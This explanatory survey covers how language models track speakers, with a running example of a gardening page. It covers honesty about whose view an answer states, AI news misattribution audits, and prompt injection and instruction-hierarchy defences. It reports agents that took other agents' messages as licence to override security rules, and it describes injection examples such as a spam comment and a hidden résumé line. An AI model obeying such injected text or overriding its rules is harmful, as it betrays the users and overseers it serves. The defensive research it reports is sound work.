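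In the formula, $v$ could be a direction for "a commenter is speaking". The score would then estimate which training documents taught the model to represent commenters, though nobody seems to have tested this. It wouldn't show who taught the model that spraying stops blight. To find that out, researchers would keep the answer about blight as the behaviour and split the training page into spans.

The result would also depend on how accurately the direction represents the speaker. Ye and colleagues' role probes responded more to style than to tags, and a speaker direction with the same weakness would trace informal writing instead of commenters. The fastest approximation that Kowal and colleagues tested, about 20 times faster than the full method, is even riskier here because it ranks documents by how strongly they activate the direction. It would tend to return comments whether or not the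 model had learned anything from them.

### How well the scores predict retraining

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers usually stop training language models before reaching one. Several studies from 2026 compared influence estimates with what happens when researchers change the training data and retrain the model.

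In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed all sentences with a given property from the training data of GPT-2-style models. They then retrained the models to confirm that they had learned the property from those sentences, and checked whether the sentences ranked highly. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. For facts, the highest share was 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Most of the top sentences for a Wikipedia fact mentioned only one of its two parts, for example Paris but not France. These sentences may well help the model, so the low figures partly reflect how models learn facts. Removing the sentences meant to support the facts lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points.

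Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested a related family of methods that follow training step by step. They removed an example from one training step, finished the training again, and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method put all examples in the right order. Existing methods assume a simpler training algorithm than AdamW, the one that developers normally use, and correcting this helped a great deal:

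| Model | Simpler algorithm assumed | AdamW taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The ranges cover different learning rates, and the estimates were worst at high ones. In tests on small image models, the estimates also got worse the more training followed the removed example. Both results suggest that it would be hard to trace a comment that a model saw early in a long pretraining run.

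Even when a method ranks training examples well by influence, deleting the top-ranked ones may not change the model's behaviour as intended. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected 2.5% of the data by influence. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses to encourage or discourage declining had strong effects in the intended direction, clearly larger than the effects of rewriting random examples in the same way.

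The scores apparently identified examples that mattered but didn't predict the effect of removing them. Kowal and colleagues had more success with deletion, perhaps because half of each of their data sets was bad, so removing the top examples changed the mix a lot. Yu and colleagues also got better results from deletion after changing the loss. When they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained on an existing benchmark, accuracy on the traced facts fell by 40% instead of 8% with one method, and by 46% instead of 30% with another.

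Matlin and colleagues warn that removing, reweighting and replacing data are different questions, and that the sum of individual scores need not equal the effect of the group. A span score of −0.7 is therefore a reason to run an experiment on moss_42's comment, but it can't replace that experiment.

### An experiment on spans

The experiment would need pages on which researchers know every source. They could invent several hundred plant diseases and write pages about each, every page containing an article, a comment that contradicts it, a reply and some spam. Because no other text mentions these diseases, the model could learn the claims only from these pages. Each claim should appear on a few dozen differently worded pages, since the effect of a single comment would probably be smaller than the random variation between training runs. The claim that spraying helps would appear in the article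 for half of the diseases and in the comment for the other half.

After training, the researchers would compute a score for every span on each of two behaviours. The first is the log-probability of "stops" minus that of "spreads" when a user asks what spraying does. Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar contrast, which cancels much of the influence of text that merely shares the topic. The second is the log-probability of the right name when a user asks who recommends spraying.

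They would then change the pages and retrain from the same starting point, with several random seeds. Suppose that moss_42 says spraying stops the disease and Reyes says it spreads it. Models that store only the claims should respond differently from models that store them with their speakers:

| Change to the pages | Only claims stored | Claims stored with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete moss_42's comment | "Stops" becomes less likely | "Stops" becomes less likely, and the model stops naming moss_42 |
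| Put the name fern_7 on the comment | No change | The model names fern_7 |
| Swap the claims of Reyes and moss_42 | Little change | The model names Reyes, and "stops" becomes more likely if it trusts article authors more |

For each change, the researchers can predict the result by scoring the altered page $z'$ as well as the original:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{changed pages}} \left[\mathcal{I}_f(z') - \mathcal{I}_f(z)\right]$$

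This includes the effect on later spans, which subtraction misses. Comparing the two for the deleted comments would show how much of a comment's effect passes through the replies below it. As a control, the researchers should also delete irrelevant comments of the same length.

If the predictions held for deletions but failed when only the name changed, span scores would be useful for finding influential passages but not for studying speaker attribution. Even if the predictions failed in both cases, the retrained models would still show whether the speaker's name had made a difference.

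## Honesty and whose view an answer states

A model could remember every claim on the gardening page together with its speaker and still mislead a user, because an answer doesn't always show whose view it gives. Suppose a user asks whether spraying tomato leaves stops blight. The answer could state any of these:

| What the answer states | Example | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the model represents as true | "No. Blight spreads on wet leaves." | The model represents the opposite, or it is mistaken about blight |
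| What a speaker in the text holds | "moss_42 says that spraying at noon stops it." | moss_42 holds some other view |
| What speakers of a certain kind usually say | "Gardeners on forums often recommend spraying at noon." | Such gardeners rarely recommend it |

All three example answers could be correct at once. A problem arises when the model doesn't indicate whose view it is giving. A base model continuing a forum thread may write "Spraying at noon stops blight" because its task is to predict what forum users write. If an assistant writes the same sentence, the user will take it as a statement about blight. The answer is an honest mistake if the model represents the claim as true, but dishonest if the model represents it as false.

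### The persona hypothesis

A model's training text may contain both "spraying stops blight" and "spraying spreads blight", with no label to show which is true. We might expect the model to repeat whichever is more common, yet probes can often separate true statements from false ones. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, offer an explanation that rests on four premises:

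1. Many sources write the training text. Each has its own beliefs and style, and none is right about everything.
2. Sources that tend to be truthful have features in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Such a group shares a "persona".
3. A model infers from the text so far which group is writing, and represents this in its activations.
4. It then continues as that group would, even on subjects where it has seen nothing from this particular source.

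If this is right, a model given a careful gardening column should describe blight as careful columnists do, even if this columnist never mentioned it.

To test whether models infer the group, Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, the TruthfulQA questions, which invite popular misconceptions. They trained linear probes to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using only its activations for the question. The best layer gave an F1 score of about 65%, better than guessing. The score rose as the model read more of the question.

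The probe did better than guessing in five of the six largest categories of question, so it wasn't relying on topic alone. But the questions also differ in wording, and the researchers suggest that the probe may detect style or a false assumption in the question. A probe that only recognised trick questions might do just as well, so the result is weak evidence that the model represents a group of speakers.

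They then fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions, with either truthful or untruthful answers, and tested it on the other 164. The answer to one question doesn't help with another, so any improvement should come from a general change in how the model answers. As controls, they also fine-tuned Alpaca on two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

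| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | Other misconceptions, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The gain on TruthfulQA is large, but "no" is often the right answer there, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to say "no". On the other misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning added only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10. Untruthful fine-tuning had a clear effect on both sets. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn to be untruthful in general than that it can learn to be truthful in general.

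The hypothesis also implies that a general tendency to be truthful can form only if truthful sources resemble each other. Joshi and colleagues tested this by training small networks on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, such as addition and subtraction, so 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. Every equation began with the name of its source. In one version, some sources were right at least 80% of the time on every operator and others at most 20%. In the other, different sources were reliable on different operators, so no truthful group existed.

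The researchers then looked at sources that had never used one of the operators. When the training data contained a truthful group, the network predicted that the most truthful of these sources would also be right about the operator it hadn't used. Without a truthful group, the network predicted that the same source would be wrong, because the source most like it was wrong about that operator.

The network seemed to compute both answers before outputting one. Probes recovered the correct answer from the activations at the equals sign in 92% to 100% of cases and the incorrect one in 79% to 96%, whether the source was truthful or not. Control probes, trained to find the answer to an unrelated operation, scored below 50%. If large language models work the same way, both "stops" and "spreads" are available when a user asks about spraying, and the model outputs the one that fits the kind of speaker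 it has inferred. It is far from certain that they do, because every equation named its source, whereas a language model often has to infer the source of web text.

### Truth, or the style of reliable text?

These experiments don't show whether the features that truthful sources share are related to truth. If a model recognised reliable text by its formal prose, moss_42 could make the claim about spraying more credible by writing it like an encyclopedia entry.

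Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed style altogether. They trained small networks on pairs of facts, each consisting of a subject and an attribute, such as a country and its capital. With probability $\rho$, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. A network that recognises the first fact as false can therefore stop expecting the second to be true. When there are many possible attributes, this saves

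$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits on the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit when half of the pairs are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even 0.08 bits was enough, but learning was slow. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and at first it still predicted the correct attribute after a false statement. A linear probe could not separate true from false until about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the network's predictions became less confident after falsehoods. A representation of truth can therefore form without stylistic cues. However, "true" here means consistent with most of the training text. If most of the web recommended spraying at noon, moss_42's claim would count as true.

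The explanation also requires false statements to cluster in real text. In 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two event mentions labelled as certainly false came from the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels normally mark events that an article presents as not having happened, so the result may show only that denials cluster. For example, the resignation in "The minister did not resign" would be labelled as certainly false even if the sentence is true.

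They also found that false context affects a real language model, Llama-3-8B. It gave the correct ending of a sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The model may have inferred an unreliable speaker, or it may just have continued a pattern of wrong answers. Either way, a model that missed the change of speaker after moss_42's claim in a comment thread might treat Reyes's reply as less reliable because of moss_42's error.

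*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests more directly what truth probes detect, using three sets of questions. In the first, the true answer was less likely than the false one. In the second, the true answer contradicted the private belief of the character the model was playing, and in the third, it broke a formatting instruction. Each of eight earlier probes failed on at least one set. A new probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with instructions, passed all three. The activations therefore seem to contain something closer to truth than to likelihood, obedience or a character's opinion. However, none of the sets tested whether the probes were detecting a scholarly style.

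A model can also speak as a certain kind of person with little change in what it represents as true. For *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B separately for 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, using 300 answers in each character's voice. They then measured how strongly the model represented statements as true, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Scores for false beliefs from the character's own time rose by only 0.05. After a more thorough form of character training, these scores rose by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs against a challenge 62% of the time, compared with 14% after the simpler training.

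### How post-training selects a speaker

A base model can write as Reyes, moss_42 or the spammer, but developers want it to answer as one particular character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters the model learned to simulate in pretraining. They call this character the Assistant. In their account, each training answer is evidence about what sort of character would give it, and training makes the Assistant more like that character.

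This would explain a result called emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also begin to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen when the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because writing it then isn't a sign of malice. Emergent misalignment also affected truth readings more than role-play did. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the readings for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale.

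Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its system prompt secret. They could train it to say that it doesn't know what the prompt contains or that it can't discuss the prompt. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is false, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more likely to lie elsewhere. By the same reasoning, rewarding confident answers about blight when the model represents doubt would select a character that pretends to be certain.

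*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model on third-person stories about human characters can transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant, even though the stories give no direct evidence about the Assistant.

The Assistant's preferences can also affect what the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss. Heads meant Claude would get a probability puzzle, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions of user text, even though it mainly trains the assistant's replies.

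*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to establish the assistant as a separate speaker much earlier. A model follows written principles to write short first-person reflections on pretraining documents. Developers insert each reflection into its document after a special marker that shows the speaker has changed. The same marker later introduces the assistant's replies. On the gardening page, this would separate the assistant's remarks from everyone else's but leave Reyes and moss_42 unlabelled.

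A model can give a false answer even when the character it is writing as is honest. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to answer those questions as Bob. Neither character lies, but the user gets a false denial from a system that has the information. A model could likewise answer a question about blight as a forum gardener who sincerely believes in spraying. The Alice and Bob case is a thought experiment, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. Still, it suggests that researchers should compare an answer with everything the model represents, not only with what the current character believes.

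### Misattribution in search and news answers

In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries showed some users advice to put glue in pizza sauce, apparently based on a joke on Reddit. An assistant that answers from web pages can make at least three kinds of error. It can retrieve an unsuitable page, attribute a claim to the wrong person, or state a claim as fact when the page only shows that somebody made it.

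The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC found all three in an audit. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

| Error | On the gardening page | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search tool finds an outdated page about blight | Copilot described a vaccine trial as under way, citing an article from 2006 |
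| Claim attribution | "Dana Reyes recommends spraying at noon" | ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, though its source named the minister |
| Endorsement | "Spraying at noon stops blight" | Copilot stated as fact a claim about NATO from an interview with a Czech politician |

One answer can contain several of these errors. When a journalist asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France comedy segment and named the broadcaster, but didn't mention that the segment was comedy. Naming the comedian wouldn't have been enough either, since people don't necessarily believe what they say in a joke. In another case, ChatGPT relied on a Reddit discussion to explain why some East Germans vote for the far-right party AfD. Such a thread can show what its users think, but it is poor evidence about voters in general.

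45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, while 6% had significant problems with separating opinion from fact. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of the quotations.

These figures don't show how often an assistant mixes up the speakers on a page it has read. The sourcing figure includes answers without links and claims that don't appear in the cited page. Gemini raised it considerably, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 24% or less for each of the other assistants. The 6% figure combines opinions stated as fact with opinions attributed to the wrong person. Some of the faulty quotations were invented rather than attributed to the wrong speaker.

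The broadcasters also had an interest in the result. They told the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, and their own journalists judged how the assistants had treated it. The answers date from May and June 2025, so current assistants may do much better or fail in other ways. In the BBC's part of the audit, significant problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% of answers in December 2024 to 3% in mid-2025, although the two rounds differed somewhat in method.

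### Misreported conversation turns

Assistants can also misreport what someone said earlier in the same conversation. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, describes two cases from his own work sessions. In the first, he told a model that he needed to get away from a software framework that day but would return later and unify it. The model approved and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", which turned the commitment he had postponed into something to avoid. In the second, he asked whether "we" were sneaking material into the wrong section of a document that he and the model had written together. The model replied, "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section".

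The first case misstates what a speaker said, and the second misstates who was responsible. Role tags in a chat identify who is speaking, so missing names can't explain either error.

Bensen then showed the first exchange to models from 10 families in 40 scripted sessions and asked them to assess it. None identified the reversal without help. Models may be bad at noticing such errors, or they may have read the exchange differently. "No 'later we'll unify'" might only mean that the day's plan should contain no postponed work. The second case is also ambiguous, since the model may have used "you" loosely.

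The paper documents two possible errors and shows that models had difficulty recognising one of them. It doesn't measure how common such errors are. Bensen rated all the responses himself and changed the wording of the prompts along the way. He proposes that models gradually lose track of which text they wrote in long sessions, but he hasn't tested this. His explanation of the first case relies partly on other models' comments about it, which are weak evidence about what happened inside the original model.

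### An honest report of the gardening page

If a user gives an assistant the gardening page with its names and asks about spraying, an honest answer could be:

> Dana Reyes, who wrote the article, says that spraying spreads blight, but moss_42, a commenter on this page, says that spraying at noon stops it. I think Reyes is right, because blight spreads on wet leaves.

The answer attributes each claim and identifies which view is the assistant's own. The assistant should include its view only if that view matches what the model represents as true, and should express doubt if the model is unsure. If the user had asked only what moss_42 thinks, the answer's third sentence would be enough. An assistant can fail even at this simpler task, since models sometimes judge a belief when the user only wants to know who holds it.

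The assistant also shouldn't say that "the gardening site" recommends or rejects spraying. In the EBU's audit, Gemini made this kind of mistake when it listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, although SVT said it had only reported other people's criticism. The assistant shouldn't present moss_42's pasted line as moss_42's own advice either.

If the assistant has only the plain text without names, it should report that one sentence recommends spraying, that another warns against it, and that the text doesn't show who wrote either. It could add that the two sentences probably come from different people, but it would be a new error to guess that a commenter wrote the first and state this as fact.

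Better speaker tracking would help with all of this and might stop a model from treating moss_42's claim as part of the article. It wouldn't help if Reyes were wrong about blight, if the search tool had fetched an outdated page, or if the model had learned a false claim from thousands of other pages. It also wouldn't stop an assistant from telling users what they want to hear when it internally represents something else as true.

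Leaving out context can mislead users even when the attribution is right. In the audit, ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to its source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of those events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of the 29.

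## The difference between who is speaking and who may give instructions

Suppose the spammer leaves a second comment on the gardening page, asking AI assistants to recommend a certain seed shop. A user then asks an assistant how to water tomatoes, and the assistant's search tool fetches the page. The spammer has no authority to instruct the user's assistant, so the assistant may mention the request but shouldn't carry it out.

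Identifying the speaker and judging the speaker's authority are separate tasks, and an assistant can fail at one but not the other. Suppose a comment on a web page tells an assistant to recommend a shop. The assistant might correctly identify the comment as a stranger's and still recommend the shop. It might also mistake the comment for the user's words and refuse anyway, perhaps because it has learned to avoid advertising. We therefore can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it identified the speaker correctly.

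### Noticing a problem and obeying anyway

Models can obey an instruction even when they can recognise that they shouldn't. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave the model Gemma-4-31B a system prompt that told it to answer only in English, then had the user ask for French. With one unrelated exchange in between, the model kept to English in 61.7% of cases, and with eight exchanges it never did. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it was almost always right. This doesn't prove that it had noticed the conflict while answering. In another test, a model did note in its written reasoning that the answer must not contain a secret code, but it still included the code when it described its instructions in pseudocode, as the user had asked.

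A similar mistake may have contributed to a security incident in 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) reports that some of the agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override their security rules. These agents may have known who sent the messages and been wrong only about the senders' authority.

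Authority can also change while the speaker and the words stay the same. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email that asks when a company's next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the assistant should only report the question. If the user instead wants the assistant to answer the emails, it should act on the question, unless the system prompt forbids sharing project details.

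### Does resisting injected text require speaker tracking?

It seems natural that an assistant must know who is speaking to resist the spammer. The argument has four steps:

1. Injected text can ask for something that would be fine if the user asked for it, such as recommending a seed shop.
2. The wording of such a request doesn't settle whether the assistant should comply. That depends on where the request came from.
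3. An assistant that always responds correctly must therefore distinguish requests by their source.
4. The source of a request is its speaker, so the assistant must track speakers.

The first step is well supported. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a job applicant who hides a line in a résumé telling the screening model to output the top score. Printing a number is harmless, so a filter for harmful requests would let the line through. The second step is true in principle, but in practice wording is often good evidence, since few users would address their own assistant as "AI assistants reading this page".

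The third step leaves out the software around the model, which can block an action regardless of where the model attributes the instruction. The fourth is the weakest, because the assistant only has to separate people with authority from people without it. By default, nobody on the gardening page has authority. The assistant can ignore every instruction there without detecting where Reyes's text ends and moss_42's begins, as long as it recognizes the whole page as tool output.

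The assistant must track who is speaking when the user gives authority to one person on the page. If the user asks for a watering schedule based on the article, the assistant should follow Reyes's advice and ignore the spammer's, even though both have the same role.

One of two ways to resist injected text without tracking its source is to recognise suspicious requests. A model or a separate filter can learn what injected text usually looks like. This catches crude attempts but misses ones like the line in the résumé. It can also block legitimate work, such as when the gardening site's owner asks an assistant to find and explain injected comments.

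A monitor that checks for conflicts with higher-ranked instructions depends less on suspicious wording. Kariyappa and Suh had a model check either the incoming messages or its own draft answer for such conflicts. Across three models, the better monitor for each reduced rule violations by 81% to 99%. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks adapted to the defence. Checking the draft also adds a step to every answer.

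The other way is to limit what any text can trigger. For example, software could require the user's confirmation before an assistant that has read a web page buys something or sends an email. This protects the user even if the model follows an instruction planted in the page. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) mentions two such systems, CaMeL and FIDES, which control the flow of instructions and data from outside the model. Such limits make the assistant less flexible, because a user who wants to order whatever seeds the article recommends needs text from the page to influence a purchase. Frequent confirmations also take time, and users may start approving them without reading them. Limiting actions also doesn't stop the spammer from changing what the answer says.

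### Instruction hierarchies and company rules

An instruction hierarchy ranks the roles in a model's input, so that the model can decide which instruction to follow when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the idea in 2024. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, use the order system, developer, user, tool. In their definition, we start with the set of all possible answers, $A_0$, and go down the ranking. If $S_i$ is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, we keep only the answers in $S_i$, unless that would leave none:

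$$A_i = \begin{cases} A_{i-1} & \text{if no answer in } A_{i-1} \text{ is also in } S_i \\ A_{i-1} \cap S_i & \text{if at least one is} \end{cases}$$

Read literally, this ranking gives the spammer what they want. An answer can explain how to water tomatoes and also recommend a seed shop, so the two requests are compatible and the ranking allows only answers that do both. A ranking therefore also needs a rule that text without authority can't add instructions of its own. Kariyappa and Suh get the same result by treating any action that higher-ranked roles haven't authorised as a conflict.

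OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, had such a rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a passage that applies it to quoted text, file attachments, tool outputs and multimodal data such as images. The April 2025 version ranked platform rules highest, so neither developers nor users can override them (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this version has an updated chain of command and a new part on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two latest versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the treatment of quoted and retrieved text has probably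 not changed much.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on fixed rules, but its approach to retrieved text is similar. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool results as information, and decide what to do about them based on what Anthropic, the developer and the user want.

Under either company's rules, an assistant that fetches the gardening page shouldn't do what the spammer asks, and it doesn't need to know which commenter wrote the request. This is harder if the user pastes the page into a message without quotation marks, because the model has to work out which words are the user's.

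### Do models obey the hierarchy?

Models from 2024 mostly didn't follow the system prompt over the user when the two conflicted. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six of them pairs of simple, contradictory formatting rules, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. The models followed 74.8% to 90.8% of such rules when there was no conflict. When there was one, they obeyed the system prompt only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model. Labelling the two rules in the prompt and stating which took priority raised the figure for Llama-70B from 14.2% to 75.8%.

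Newer models do much better, though their results vary widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations. On average, the models upheld the system prompt against a conflicting user message in 84.6% of tests and resisted instructions in tool output in 69.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the instructions in tool output every time, while Qwen 3 235B did so only 5.4% of the time. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company. Their attacks used fixed templates, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

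Much depends on what the injected text asks for:

| Request in the tool output | Tests in which models resisted it |
|---|---|
| Close other people's support tickets | 94.0% |
| Reveal another ticket's details | 86.8% |
| Skip a tool call that the task requires | 63.9% |
| Add some text to the answer | 46.2% |
| Answer in another language | 45.9% |
| Misreport what the source says | 45.4% |

The spammer's request is most like the one to add text, which models resisted less than half the time. Such requests are often compatible with the user's task, so a model that has learned only to resolve conflicts might follow them. Restricting the assistant's tools would help with the first two requests in the table but not with the last three, which affect only the wording of the answer. Complying with the last request would also be dishonest, since the user would get a false account of the page.

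### Training on conflicts

Developers can train models on examples of conflicting instructions. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-Mini, using simple tasks that a program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. During training, a second model kept searching for messages that would make the current version fail. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

The researchers also ran an adaptive test, in which attackers can revise their attempts after seeing how the defended model responds. They recruited 127 people and paid bonuses for success. The recruits broke the original model's rules on 36.2% of tasks and the trained model's on 11.7%, or 7.1% when a monitor checked its answers. When the researchers trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate kept rising.

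The training slightly reduced the model's usefulness in ordinary conversations. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for matching users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The reduction was larger when the researchers left out the training examples that looked forbidden but were harmless. The model refused too often, and its helpfulness on sensitive requests was 61.3%, compared with 77.3% when they included those examples.

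Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues trained models on a kind of conflict missing from earlier training sets, in which two messages are each an instruction to process the other. For example, the system message might be an instruction to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message is an instruction to swap capital and small letters in the system message. The correct answer is the user's message inside tags, with no letters swapped. The model learns to process an instruction as text without obeying it.

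The researchers measured performance with a conflict as a percentage of performance without one. Training on 9,544 examples of such conflicts raised this percentage by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B, on tasks quite unlike the training examples. Average performance on tasks without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 1.1 points for Gemma4-12B. In a few cases the percentage exceeded 100, meaning that a model did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers regard this as over-defence. They did not test attacks adapted to the trained models.

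### Shortcuts that look like role learning

A model can score well after such training without having learned what the roles mean. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of the hierarchy. They then gave it a system prompt that told it to refuse certain requests, and added a sentence lifting that restriction. The model should still have refused if the sentence was in the user's message, but could comply if it was in the system prompt. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time in the first case and 99.2% in the second. Before fine-tuning, it had refused 100% and 74% of the time, so it had distinguished the roles better. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to refuse whenever it encountered such a sentence, whoever wrote it.

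The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmless examples only, so that it couldn't memorise what attacks look like. The model learned to treat familiar kinds of task as instructions. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this, and the model then resisted 96% of one set of attempts to extract its system prompt, up from 33%.

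But the retrained model had learned another shortcut, treating text near the start of the input as the instruction. In one test, it followed its system prompt perfectly until the researchers put a general sentence such as "You are an AI assistant" ahead of the main instruction. Its accuracy then fell below 50%. To check that position was responsible, they kept the words the same and changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. As the main instruction's encoded position moved further from the start, the model increasingly failed to treat it as an instruction.

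In an ordinary chat, the system prompt comes first, so the shortcut works well enough that standard tests can miss it. Ye and colleagues' role probes likewise responded to position as well as style.

### Marking the source of every token

Role tags usually mark only where a message starts and ends. If this isn't enough for models to identify the role of the text in between, developers could mark the source of each token instead. The methods below range from marks in the text to changes in the model.

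The simplest method is to mark the text, which needs no training. Software changes the fetched text, such as by putting a special character between all the words, and the prompt explains that text marked this way is data. Hines and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and called it spotlighting. Zverev and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that prompting methods like this don't reliably separate instructions from data. A warning alone has some effect. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, which also used fixed attacks, models resisted injected instructions 63.4% of the time with no warning about tool output, 69.3% with a short warning and 76.2% with a detailed one. The detailed warning raised Grok 4.20 from 31.0% to 88.9% but made no difference to Qwen 3 235B.

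Language models receive instructions and data as one string of text. Chen, Piet and colleagues compare this to early payphones, which sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so people could make free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. In their system, StruQ, an application supplies the instructions and data separately. The software joins them with reserved separators and deletes anything in the data that imitates a separator. They fine-tune the model to ignore instructions in the data.

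With Llama and Mistral models, StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack to below 2%, with little or no loss of usefulness. Optimised attacks were more successful. StruQ reduced the success rate against Llama from 97% to 9% when another language model repeatedly revised the injected text, but only from 97% to 58% when the attackers used Llama's gradients to search for effective text.

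Wang and colleagues marked every token through its position number, leaving a gap in the numbering between the system message and the user's message. If the last token of the system message is at position $k$, the first token of the user's message gets position $k + 1 + d$ instead of $k + 1$, where $d$ is a fixed number such as 512. The order of the tokens within each message stays the same. They then fine-tuned the model with the new position numbers.

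Adding the gap raised the rate of correct responses to attempts to extract the system prompt from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was smaller on attempts to take over the task, and Llama did slightly worse on one set of attacks. The gap also made the models less dependent on having the main instruction at the start. Accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by one or two percentage points for Llama and not at all for Gemma. The attacks came from existing collections, so attackers had no chance to adapt to the gap.

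**Segment and rotated embeddings.** Before the first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Normally "water" has the same embedding whether the user or a web page supplied it. Wu and colleagues' instructional segment embeddings (ISE) add a learned list of numbers to each token according to its role. Zverev and colleagues' method, ASIDE, rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instructions unchanged. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and changes every pair as follows:

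$$(a, b) \longrightarrow (-b, a)$$

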